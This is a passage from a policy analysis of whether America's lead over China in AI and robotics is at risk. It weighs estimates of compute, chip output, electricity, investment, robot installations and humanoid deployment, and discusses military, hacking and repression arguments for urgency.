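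Epoch's researchers made the estimate mainly from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the chips could draw, and combined this with what they knew about Huawei's chips and sales. To decide whether a building was in use, they looked for signs such as spinning fans and parked cars. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that they checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. The number of chips is still an inference, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for Horinger to equal Colossus 2.

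The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Horinger accounts for less than 2% of the 2026 total, so it is a poor guide to the compute available to the whole country. About a million of the 4.6 million are chips that Chinese companies use remotely through foreign cloud services. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, a comparison more relevant to frontier models than either the Horinger figure or the national total.

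National totals are very uncertain. In April 2026 a ChinaTalk analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access, and put China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen this number started from what people use AI for and got 2.8 million. The agreement is only weak reassurance, because the second estimate depends heavily on an uncertain assumption about how many chips are in use. According to ChinaTalk, the colleague estimated that running and training AI in China takes about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of the country's AI chips are working at any one time. The plausible range for that share was 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

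Measuring data centres by power makes China look much stronger. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States, so China has more than 40% as much. However, power capacity doesn't measure how many AI chips a data centre contains or how good they are.

The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November 2026 by Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also finds a large gap. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commissioners believe that the gap in compute remains significant, mainly because of American export restrictions. They also report that Chinese companies have remotely used Nvidia chips located in countries such as Malaysia. The commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, so it has no obvious reason to play down China's progress.

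### Chip production

The gap in chipmaking is larger still. Anthropic cites an outside analysis of product plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In testimony from June, Feith used Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, or roughly 1% to 2% as many. Feith's figures compare Huawei with all American production, while the analysis Anthropic cites compares it with Nvidia alone. Nvidia's rivals now add a significant amount to the American total. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, over 40% of the total that the Institute for Progress gives for China.

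Huawei's main problem at the moment is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, so the extra memory will help Huawei less than one might expect. The Review Commission lists other obstacles, including the logic chips that do the calculations, chipmaking machinery, and CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI developers rely on.

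Still, China can use chips it didn't make. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if Washington allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips into China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's 2% or 4% is therefore a bad measure of how much compute China has, though it does show how dependent China is on foreign chips.

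Chinese companies can train AI models on Chinese chips. *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that the delivery company Meituan trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips and that China Telecom trained another on 8,192 Huawei chips. The article also quotes the founder of the AI company MiniMax, who gave his new model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of compute. His comment is more persuasive than the success stories, since Chinese state media has little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

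### Electricity

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" that could end the American lead in AI, and wants the US government to speed up power plant construction.

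The totals don't show how much electricity is available for AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that Americans have more per person. The point about industry is fair, but the per-person figure is hardly relevant, because a data centre needs spare power in one place. Her best argument is that electricity can't replace missing chips. A Chinese site using Huawei's chips needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as one using Nvidia's newest chips for the same compute. China could probably supply that electricity if it had enough chips.

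American companies may be short of electricity rather than chips. They can buy the best chips, but a new transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years to build. Electricity is therefore a reason to expect American growth to slow, but it only weakly suggests that China will overtake the United States.

### Investment and talent

Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the Chinese figure excludes much of the money that comes through government funds, and both figures leave out most of what large companies spend from their own revenue. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs's projections that in 2026 five large American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment, and their main Chinese counterparts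 about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Money also buys different things in the two countries, since AI researchers cost far less in China but Chinese companies often can't buy the best chips at any price.

China leads the world in AI papers and patents, and Brookings notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. But paper counts don't measure the ability to build a frontier model, and many Chinese researchers work in America. Qian cites a study in which 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

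The study is good evidence against a mass return to China. But it only followed people who had already moved to America, so it would miss any rise in the number of graduates who never left China. DeepSeek's small staff could mean that the company is short of people, or that it needs fewer of them to stay close to its American rivals.

### Downloads and users

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest family of variants on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the Review Commission (Luong 2026), counts over 100,000 models that other people had made from Qwen models. Chinese models also often rank first by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models.

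These are real successes, but the counts leave out much of the competition. Nobody can download a closed model, so most of the leading American products don't appear in the Hugging Face figures. Those figures also count a quickly made, abandoned variant the same as one used to run a factory. OpenRouter's customers can choose among many models, and low prices explain much of the Chinese models' popularity there. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models.

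Adoption could still matter more than the best score. Luong argues that cheap open models let Chinese manufacturers put AI into factories and collect industrial data without needing the most advanced chips. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, but he pointed to other factors that might matter, including robots.

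### How a six-month lag fits with a 14-to-1 ratio

The contest looks close based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 6.5-month lag, derived from Epoch's dated scores, but hopeless for China based on Horinger's 7% share, a ratio of about 14 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.07). The two figures are easier to compare when both are expressed in months.

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre on record was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so it is two years behind. Epoch's growth rate gives a similar lag, since the record has doubled every seven months and a ratio of 14 to 1 is about 3.8 doublings, or 27 months.

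China's models lag America's by less than its data centres do because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. A follower can therefore match last year's best model with much less compute than the leader needed. The Institute for Progress uses this reasoning to convert a 16-fold advantage in training compute into a lead of only 13 months. At the same rate, a 14-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about 12 months.

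The institute estimates that distillation then cuts the 13-month lead roughly in half, to the actual lag of 6.5 months. It is hard to tell how much of that reduction comes from distillation, because better Chinese research or uncounted chips would also shorten the lag. Brookings considers distillation a serious problem but says that it can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. Anthropic replies that finding such innovations takes a great deal of compute, so better-equipped laboratories should find more of them. Either way, distillation makes the lag a poor guide to what Chinese companies could do on their own. Because distillation requires a better model to copy, it can help a company stay close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

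The six-month lag partly supports the first premise, since one bad year at the American laboratories could erase a lead of that length. The same figure applies to the second premise, on whether being second for that long would do lasting harm. The compute ratio bears on whether China could pull ahead and stay there, and on the fourth premise, that time is short. If Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's, China is unlikely to overtake with its own chips in the next year or two, and Congress has time to legislate. Anthropic, however, argues from similar figures that the chance to secure a longer lead may soon pass, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors.

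Measurements can't settle whether the American lead is "at risk" without a standard for how large it needs to be. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The figures do show that China's access to American technology is a more immediate threat to the lead than Chinese chipmaking. Chinese companies get much of their compute from American-designed chips, and some of their models' abilities probably come from American models. The United States can influence both without putting its own AI industry on a crisis footing.

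## Measuring China's lead in robotics

The United States is behind China in robotics. Factories in China installed over nine times as many industrial robots as American factories in 2025, and Chinese companies shipped nearly all of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. American companies are ahead mainly in the software that lets a robot handle tasks nobody has programmed step by step. The first premise of the crisis claim, that the American lead is at risk, therefore doesn't fit robot production. People who consider robotics an emergency need to argue instead that the United States may soon be too far behind to catch up.

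### What the statistics count

Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) defines industrial robots as automatic machines that move in at least three directions and that a factory can reprogram for different jobs. Typical examples are large arms that weld car bodies or move parts between machines. Most repeat a programmed movement, often behind a safety fence.

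Collaborative robots, or cobots, are usually lighter arms with sensors and force limits that let people work beside them. Statistics on industrial robots include cobots. Deloitte (2026) reports that almost 65,000 of the more than 500,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 were cobots, or roughly one in eight.

Mobile robots move themselves around. They include carts that carry goods through warehouses and four-legged machines, called quadrupeds, that inspect industrial sites. Most humanoids can also walk or roll, but analysts usually count them separately because manufacturers hope humanoids will eventually do many human jobs.

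### Industrial robots

The standard figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. American factories installed almost 38,500, their third-highest total on record, and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market. But installations grew by 12% in the United States and 20% in China, so the gap widened.

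China's lead is smaller when measured by all robots in use than by new installations, because much of its buying is recent. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that China had 2,027,000 working industrial robots in 2024. TechNode's *China installed nearly 300,000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025) puts the American number at 400,000, so China had about five times as many.

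China also has far more factory workers. IFR adjusts for this by measuring robot density, the number of working industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* reports that the United States ranked eighth in the world in 2024 with a density of 307, while China ranked 22nd with 166. South Korea ranked first with 1,220. The Chinese figure uses updated data from the country's statistics bureau, so it isn't comparable with densities based on older counts of Chinese workers.

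Dividing each country's robots by its density gives the number of workers that IFR must have used. For China this is 2,027,000 ÷ 166 × 10,000, or about 122 million, and for the United States it is 400,000 ÷ 307 × 10,000, or about 13 million. Those totals make it possible to compare new installations per worker as well:

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|---|
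| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 400,000 | 5.1 |
| Manufacturing workers implied by the density figures, 2024 | 122 million | 13 million | 9.4 |
| Robots in use per 10,000 workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 | 0.5 |
| Robots installed in 2025 per 10,000 workers | 29 | 30 | 1.0 |

China installs nine times as many robots as the United States, but about the same number per worker. Robot density, the number of robots in use per worker, is still rising faster in China, which starts from a lower base and probably has fewer old robots to replace. In 2024, density grew by 17% in China and 4% in North America. If China and the United States continued at those rates, China would catch up around 2029.

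Adjusting for the number of workers also favors the United States, because American factories produce much more per worker. Adjusting for output would leave China well ahead. For example, if Chinese manufacturers produced twice as much value as American ones, they would still have installed 4.6 times as many robots per dollar of output.

Wages also matter, because a robot saves more money when it does a well-paid worker's job. *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (Wang and Marsh, 2026) reports that the United States uses only 70% as many robots as its wages would predict, so its eighth place is less impressive than it looks. Just 8.3% of American manufacturing firms use any robots.

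Density is the better measure of how automated a typical factory is, but most arguments for urgency are about robot makers, and total installations better measure how much business they have. China's low density helps robot makers because it leaves room for growth. China would need about 1.7 million more robots to match America's 2024 density, nearly five years of installations at the 2025 rate. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR considers the Chinese market far from saturated and expects it to grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029.

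Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%, down from 57% in 2024 because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster. TechNode cites unpublished IFR data, first reported by the *New York Times*, showing that China made about a third of the world's industrial robots in 2024, up from a quarter the year before. Since China installed 54% of the world's new robots in 2024, it must still have imported many of them.

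### Cobots, quadrupeds and humanoids

China seems to be further ahead in the newer kinds of robot. According to Understanding Robots, a website that covers the industry, Chinese companies made almost 90% of the cobots shipped within China in 2023 and over 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. The cobot figure isn't evidence of dominance outside China. Unitree, the best-known Chinese maker of quadrupeds, also makes humanoids. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in June 2026 that Unitree was making the cheapest possible machines of both kinds and might eventually dominate the market.

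The 97% figure is a large share of a small market. Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about one for every 64 industrial robots China installed that year. Arthur D. Little's *Humanoids Dominate the Headlines, but Specialized Physical AI Captures Value* estimates that humanoids account for $2–3 billion of an $18 billion market for physical AI. Counting units also treats a small, cheap humanoid the same as an expensive one built for factory work, which favours countries that make cheap ones.

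### The Special Competitive Studies Project's verdict

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Eric Schmidt's think tank, believes China has a "decisive lead" in robotics for manufacturing. SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* scores the two countries from 1 to 5 in five categories. The United States is narrowly ahead in innovation, thanks to its robot software. It is behind in industrial capacity, the market for robots, the supply of skilled workers and "national leverage", roughly the government's ability to organise the industry. SCSP expects China's lead to keep growing unless the United States makes a concerted effort.

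In March 2026 SCSP set up a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, a private body chaired by SCSP's president and two senators, Republican Ted Budd and Democrat Elissa Slotkin. SCSP (2026) released the commission's preliminary report on 13 October, with a headline that America leads in robotics innovation but "Is Not on Track to Lead in Physical AI". Understanding Robots quotes the report's claim that physical AI at scale "will define the next industrial era", and says one of the report's main conclusions was that America needs to coordinate its efforts better.

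The commissioners include executives from Nvidia, Boston Dynamics and the American arm of the Japanese robot maker FANUC, according to SCSP's announcement. Their companies would benefit from federal support for robotics. That is a reason to be careful about the word "decisive", which is a judgement about what the numbers mean. It is little reason to doubt that China installs far more robots, because IFR's figures show this independently.

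The scoring method is also partly circular. SCSP marks the United States down on national leverage for lacking a comprehensive robotics strategy, then recommends that it adopt one. A new strategy would improve the American score even if it led to no additional robots. The scores for industrial capacity are more informative because they reflect factories and suppliers that China already has.

### How deployment could produce a lasting lead

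The most important argument for urgency is that a lead in robotics reinforces itself. *The Deployment Gap*, Cheung's article for the Wilson Center, calls this a flywheel. Robots at work produce data that developers use to improve them, and better robots are less risky to buy, so more customers buy them. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told SCSP's October conference that the most important factor in improving robots was getting them out to practise.

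Developers could train chatbots on text from the internet, but robotics has no comparable store of data on how hard to grip a wet bottle or what to do after dropping it. A robot has to learn such things from its own experience, from human demonstrations or from simulations, so a company with thousands of robots at work has an advantage over a company with ten.

Selling more robots also lowers the cost of making them. For many products, unit cost falls by a fairly constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. If robots became 15% cheaper to build with each doubling, a company that had built nine times as many as its rival would have costs about 40% lower. It could then charge less and sell more, even if it learned nothing from the data.

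The argument about cost is stronger than the argument about data. SCSP says that China's two million industrial robots give it a self-reinforcing data advantage, but most of those robots repeat a single task, such as the same weld, and record very little about how to handle unfamiliar objects. The useful data comes from robots that face varied tasks and sometimes fail at them, and China has far fewer of these than the total might suggest.

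The data also goes to companies rather than countries. If a hundred Chinese companies each have a few dozen humanoids and keep their data to themselves, none of them may learn faster than a single American company with a large fleet. China has begun to build shared training centres, which could change this. Simulation can also reduce the need for data from real robots. Grab, the Singaporean transport company, solves a task in simulation and with a few robots before it considers using hundreds. SCSP thinks American companies dominate robot simulation. It is still unclear how much real experience simulation can replace, especially for tasks that depend on touch.

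*Understanding Robots* says the loop has arguably started for Chinese legged robots and is much less advanced in the United States. Unitree's low prices and growing sales seem to support that view. They are weaker evidence that the loop has made humanoids good at useful jobs, because customers can buy a robot for many other reasons.

### Suppliers, magnets and weapons factories

Chinese robot makers can also redesign their products quickly. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Understanding Robots that component suppliers are packed so closely together in one area of Shenzhen that an engineer who needs a new part can drive to a supplier and have it within a couple of hours. A company that has to wait two weeks for each part can test far fewer designs in a year.

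This advantage would be hard for the United States to copy, even with help from its allies. Cheung recommends a secure supply chain among allies for motors, sensors, batteries and other parts. But a network stretching from Michigan to Japan and Germany would be slower than one in a single city. It could protect the United States against a Chinese embargo, but it wouldn't give American designers anything like Shenzhen's speed.

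SCSP says that American robot makers rely heavily on imported components and that, in a crisis, the country couldn't quickly increase production of the machines its factories need. Rare-earth magnets are the clearest weakness. They make electric motors small and powerful enough for robot joints, and China produces most of the world's supply. The US government has started to respond. In 2025 the Pentagon made a deal with the mining company MP Materials that included investment, a ten-year price floor and a long-term promise to buy magnets.

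Officials also worry about the security of foreign robots used in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission, which restricted imports of new robot models in July 2026, warned that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or could take control of the machines remotely, according to The Straits Times's *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*. This risk depends more on how secure the robots are than on which country leads in robotics, since even the leading country could buy an insecure machine.

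Robots matter for defence mainly because factories use them to make weapons. In October 2026, President Trump accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, though he chose trade talks over immediate tariffs. According to his proclamation, such machinery helps automate the building of missiles, aircraft and ships, and defence manufacturers need it to increase production quickly (The Vanguard USA, *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports*, 2026). CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* adds that robots can achieve the extreme precision that aerospace parts require. Robbins (2026), who heads a trade association for makers of robots and drones, told Congress in April that America's problem is scale rather than invention.

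The Commerce Department found that the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, but that doesn't necessarily mean it depends on China. The robot maker FANUC is Japanese, and Germany and Japan are both major makers of factory equipment. A war with China could disrupt shipping from Japan, but allied suppliers have no obvious reason to cut America off. A blockade would also take time to have its full effect, because robots already in American factories would keep working until they needed spare parts or software that nobody could supply. The more immediate danger is that the country would struggle to build new weapons plants during a long war.

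### China's programme to put humanoids to work

In June 2026, China's industry ministry and the agency that oversees its state-owned companies began a national programme to move humanoid robots from laboratories into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. According to Cheung, they plan to identify more than 100 valuable uses by the end of the year and build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids. Provincial governments and centrally controlled state companies must provide real workplaces, connect robot makers with users, and check whether the robots improve productivity, safety and reliability. When a robot succeeds at a task, similar sites are supposed to adopt the same use.

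The programme is meant to supply the customers that humanoid makers lack. The state had done much more to help companies make humanoids than to find work for them. Cheung cites a Reuters review which found that Chinese authorities had directed more than $20 billion toward humanoids and related technologies. Government purchases of humanoids and related systems were worth only 214 million yuan (about $30 million) in 2024, up from 4.7 million yuan the year before.

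Cheung sees the programme as a clever way to get promising new products past the stage at which nobody will risk buying them. It could also be a sign that humanoids aren't yet worth buying, since a government rarely has to tell companies to find uses for something they already want. Both interpretations could be correct, because early customers may lose money on robots that later become useful. A state that owns many companies can make them bear those losses for longer than private firms would.

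China could meet the plan's target of being able to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids without putting that many to work. Even 50,000 would be only about a seventh of the industrial robots China installed in 2025. State companies might buy humanoids to please officials and then leave them idle. The requirement to measure productivity is therefore the most valuable part of the plan, provided that managers report failures honestly.

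### How much useful work humanoids do

Shipment figures count humanoids bought for research, display or entertainment together with those that do useful work. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies can build and sell humanoids, but poor evidence of how much work the robots do.

Most known workplace deployments are trials. Wood reports in *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* that the Chinese company Galbot has deployed more than 1,000 robots in shops, logistics sites and pharmacy chains in China. That is a substantial number for such a new industry. By contrast, Cheung describes a training centre in Beijing that had just over 120 robots spread across more than 30 kinds of work, or about four for each. That may be enough to collect data and find faults, but it is too few for an industrial workforce.

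Galbot's chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli, told Wood's conference panel that robots work well in familiar or partly structured places and struggle in unfamiliar ones. Galbot chooses its sites accordingly. Fetching boxes from known shelves in a pharmacy is much easier for a robot than tidying a stranger's kitchen. Om Nalamasu, the chief technology officer of the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, described 2024 as the year of proofs of concept, 2025 as the year of demonstrations and 2026 as the time for pilots. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, agreed that full adoption had not begun.

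Videos are an especially bad guide to what humanoids can do. Arthur D. Little warns that many demonstrations are pre-programmed or rely on a remote operator, and that some are entirely AI-generated. Hands are particularly difficult, because factory work often requires feeling when a part is slipping or a connector has clicked into place, and a robot can walk well and still be unable to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that important hardware breakthroughs haven't been made yet and that even recent advances aren't ready for mass production.

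These limits apply to American humanoids as well, so China still leads. But if neither country's humanoids can yet do much profitable work, the United States has lost little output so far by having fewer of them. It may still be losing experience that will matter later.

### Weaknesses in China's position

China's robot makers also depend on foreign parts. They have traditionally bought many of their most precise gears and bearings from Japan and Germany, where specialist companies have spent decades learning to make parts that stay accurate after millions of movements. Foreign suppliers also installed 159,000 robots in China in 2025, four times the whole American market, which suggests that many Chinese factories still prefer foreign machines for some jobs. SCSP thinks the foreign suppliers' advantage is shrinking, as China is rapidly developing first-rate precision gears and motors.

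In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. It said that more than 150 companies were making them, and that too many similar products could flood the market. The warning is more persuasive because the agency wants the industry to succeed. But a bubble wouldn't necessarily help the United States. Many companies could fail while the survivors kept the cheap parts, trained engineers and factories that the boom had paid for, as happened in the solar panel industry.

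American companies have the advantage in robot software. SCSP says they dominate vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. A robot with such a model can attempt a new task without an engineer writing a program for it. Arthur D. Little also puts the United States ahead in the "mind" of the robot and China ahead in the "body". It considers the systems that let robots learn from the physical world the least mature part.

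How much the American lead in software helps the United States depends on what is holding robots back. If the main obstacle is intelligence, American companies are ahead in what matters most, and they could put their software into bodies from Japan, South Korea or their own factories. China has the better position if the main obstacle is a lack of cheap, durable hardware. CSET's findings suggest that both obstacles are serious. The software lead may also be easier to lose than China's hardware lead, because American companies would need years to build a network of suppliers like Shenzhen's. Deloitte notes that researchers worldwide can now use capabilities that companies once kept to themselves, and a Chinese company can download a published model in a day.

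The United States also has less power to slow China down in robotics than in AI. Understanding Robots points out that American debates about AI are often about how far to restrict China's access to compute, whereas debates about robotics are mostly about making American companies more competitive. Chinese robot makers use American chips and software, but China already has the factories, the customers and most of the suppliers.

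### How urgent the gap is

The answer is different for industrial robots and humanoids. China's lead in industrial robots is large and well measured, but an American manufacturer that wants a welding arm can buy a good one from an allied country this year. The main reasons so few American firms use robots are probably cost, a shortage of skilled technicians and reluctance to reorganise a working factory. These problems are serious, but the figures give no reason to think that the United States will lose the chance to fix them.

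The case for moving quickly is stronger for humanoids, because their makers might gain a lasting advantage while the market is still small. But the small market also makes it uncertain how much that advantage would be worth. Nobody knows whether a general-purpose humanoid will beat cheaper, specialised machines at most jobs, and Cheung himself advises the US government to buy robots that solve particular problems rather than favour the human shape.

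Repeat orders from private companies spending their own money would be the best early sign that China's lead in humanoid robots is self-reinforcing. Shipments to state-owned companies are much weaker evidence. Other useful measures would be how many hours the robots work without a remote operator, how often they break down, and what each completed task costs compared with paying a person or using a simpler machine.

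## Whether losing the lead would do lasting harm

A country that falls behind in a technology can usually buy it, copy it or catch up within a few years. The second premise of the crisis claim is that the United States could never undo the damage from losing its lead in AI. The evidence so far suggests that even a few months in second place could do real harm in hacking and cyber defence. Permanent harm is much less certain, because it would probably require AI progress to become far faster than it is now while copying stayed slow.

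### The military argument

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country a few years behind in AI would soon be decades behind in weapons of every kind. Superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, he argues, and might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country that trails only in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other weapons.

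Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving very quickly.

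In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Its owner could assign ten million each to weapons research, making drones and intelligence. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

Hacking is the most immediate danger. After the makers of the Firefox browser got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is better evidence than the Gulf War comparison, because the model exists and hackers don't need factories to use it.

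Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is less worried. He replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that many of Firefox's systems turned out to be fairly well protected, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. Defenders can also patch a flaw once they find it, so this kind of advantage is temporary. But the harm could last longer, because a spy who got into a power company's network before it patched the flaw might still be there a year later.

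### Repression and global rules

Dictators need soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that powerful AI would remove this limit on their power. It could read a whole country's communications, list everyone who disagreed with the government, and control armed drones that always obey. Aschenbrenner adds that no past dictatorship lasted forever, partly because of coups and revolts, which a perfectly loyal robot army could prevent.

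Repression using AI is the most clearly lasting harm in the case for urgency, but it depends only loosely on which country is ahead. The Chinese government could watch its own citizens even with the second-best model. Amodei accepts that several powers might each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. An American lead would only delay repression in China unless the United States used that lead to keep China from ever getting such AI. The lead matters more to people outside China, who would have to fear conquest or pressure from abroad.

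Anthropic also believes that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Ding doubts that technology carries a political system so easily. He notes that Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship. This is good evidence about models that buyers can download and alter, but weaker evidence about a data centre that a Chinese company runs abroad, since the company could monitor its customers or cut them off.

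### From a short lead to a decisive strategic advantage

The argument that even a few months' lead is precious depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom defined this as a technological or other advantage "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get the outcome one prefers across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. This second definition doesn't require conquest, but a country that could defeat everyone for a year and then lost its edge wouldn't meet it.

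Recursive self-improvement is supposed to supply the permanence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The argument from there to a decisive advantage has four steps:

1. AI takes over most of the research that produces better AI.
2. Each new model speeds up this research, so its successor arrives sooner.
3. The leader gets there first and pulls away while its rival still depends on slower human researchers.
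4. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons, hacking tools and factories that the rival can neither match nor resist.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible turning point after which the leader's AI would let it hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Amodei calls the danger of such a lead a "runaway advantage". Anthropic expects the American advantage in chips to matter even more as models do more AI research themselves.

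### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's answer to these dangers is the "entente" of democracies he proposed in 2024. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him comparing the entente's offer of shared AI benefits to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

The June 2026 version gives the coalition more to do. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, make it easier to approve new medicines across borders, and build drones and cyber defences together. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei wants membership to become so attractive that the whole world eventually joins.

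The plan works only if the coalition's lead is large enough to make joining look better than competing. Amodei's image of Marines and swordsmen is based on an assumed three-year gap, about six times the current one. He doesn't claim that today's lead is enough, which is why he wants much tighter chip controls.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy and the military balance. The scenarios differ mainly because of what American officials do in 2026.

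| | Commanding lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Officials close gaps in the chip controls, curb distillation and promote American AI abroad | Officials leave the gaps open or loosen the controls |
| Models | American models are 12–24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Markets abroad | Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
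| Hacking | Democracies use AI to find and fix weaknesses before Chinese hackers can exploit them | Chinese hackers get into more critical systems |
| Power | The lead attracts allies and gives Washington leverage over Beijing | China puts AI to use faster, and the balance shifts in its favour |

To build a commanding lead, American officials would stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. They would also make it harder to copy American models through distillation. With less computing power and fewer chances to copy, Chinese companies would fall further behind. A model released in America in 2028 would have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to set rules. More countries would choose American AI, and the larger coalition would strengthen the lead.

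In the other scenario, Chinese companies keep their access to American chips and models. They stay close enough to the frontier that small differences in quality matter less than how quickly China uses AI. Anthropic expects the Chinese government to promote its use across the economy and the armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba win foreign customers by charging less.

The near-parity scenario looks a lot like 2026, with Chinese models only months behind. Anthropic mostly worries that they will stay that close, so its case is more about failing to widen the lead than about losing it, although it also warns in the same document that China could overtake the United States. Anthropic could answer that a gap of a few months will matter more once models are more powerful. That may be true, but it depends on how fast AI is improving by then.

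Two scenarios are also too few to cover the possible outcomes. Washington could tighten the controls and Chinese companies could still stay close through better research, or China could fall behind in models and still use AI more widely. Anthropic lists four "fronts" of competition: the intelligence of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. A country could easily be ahead on some and behind on others.

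### Whether there is a finish line

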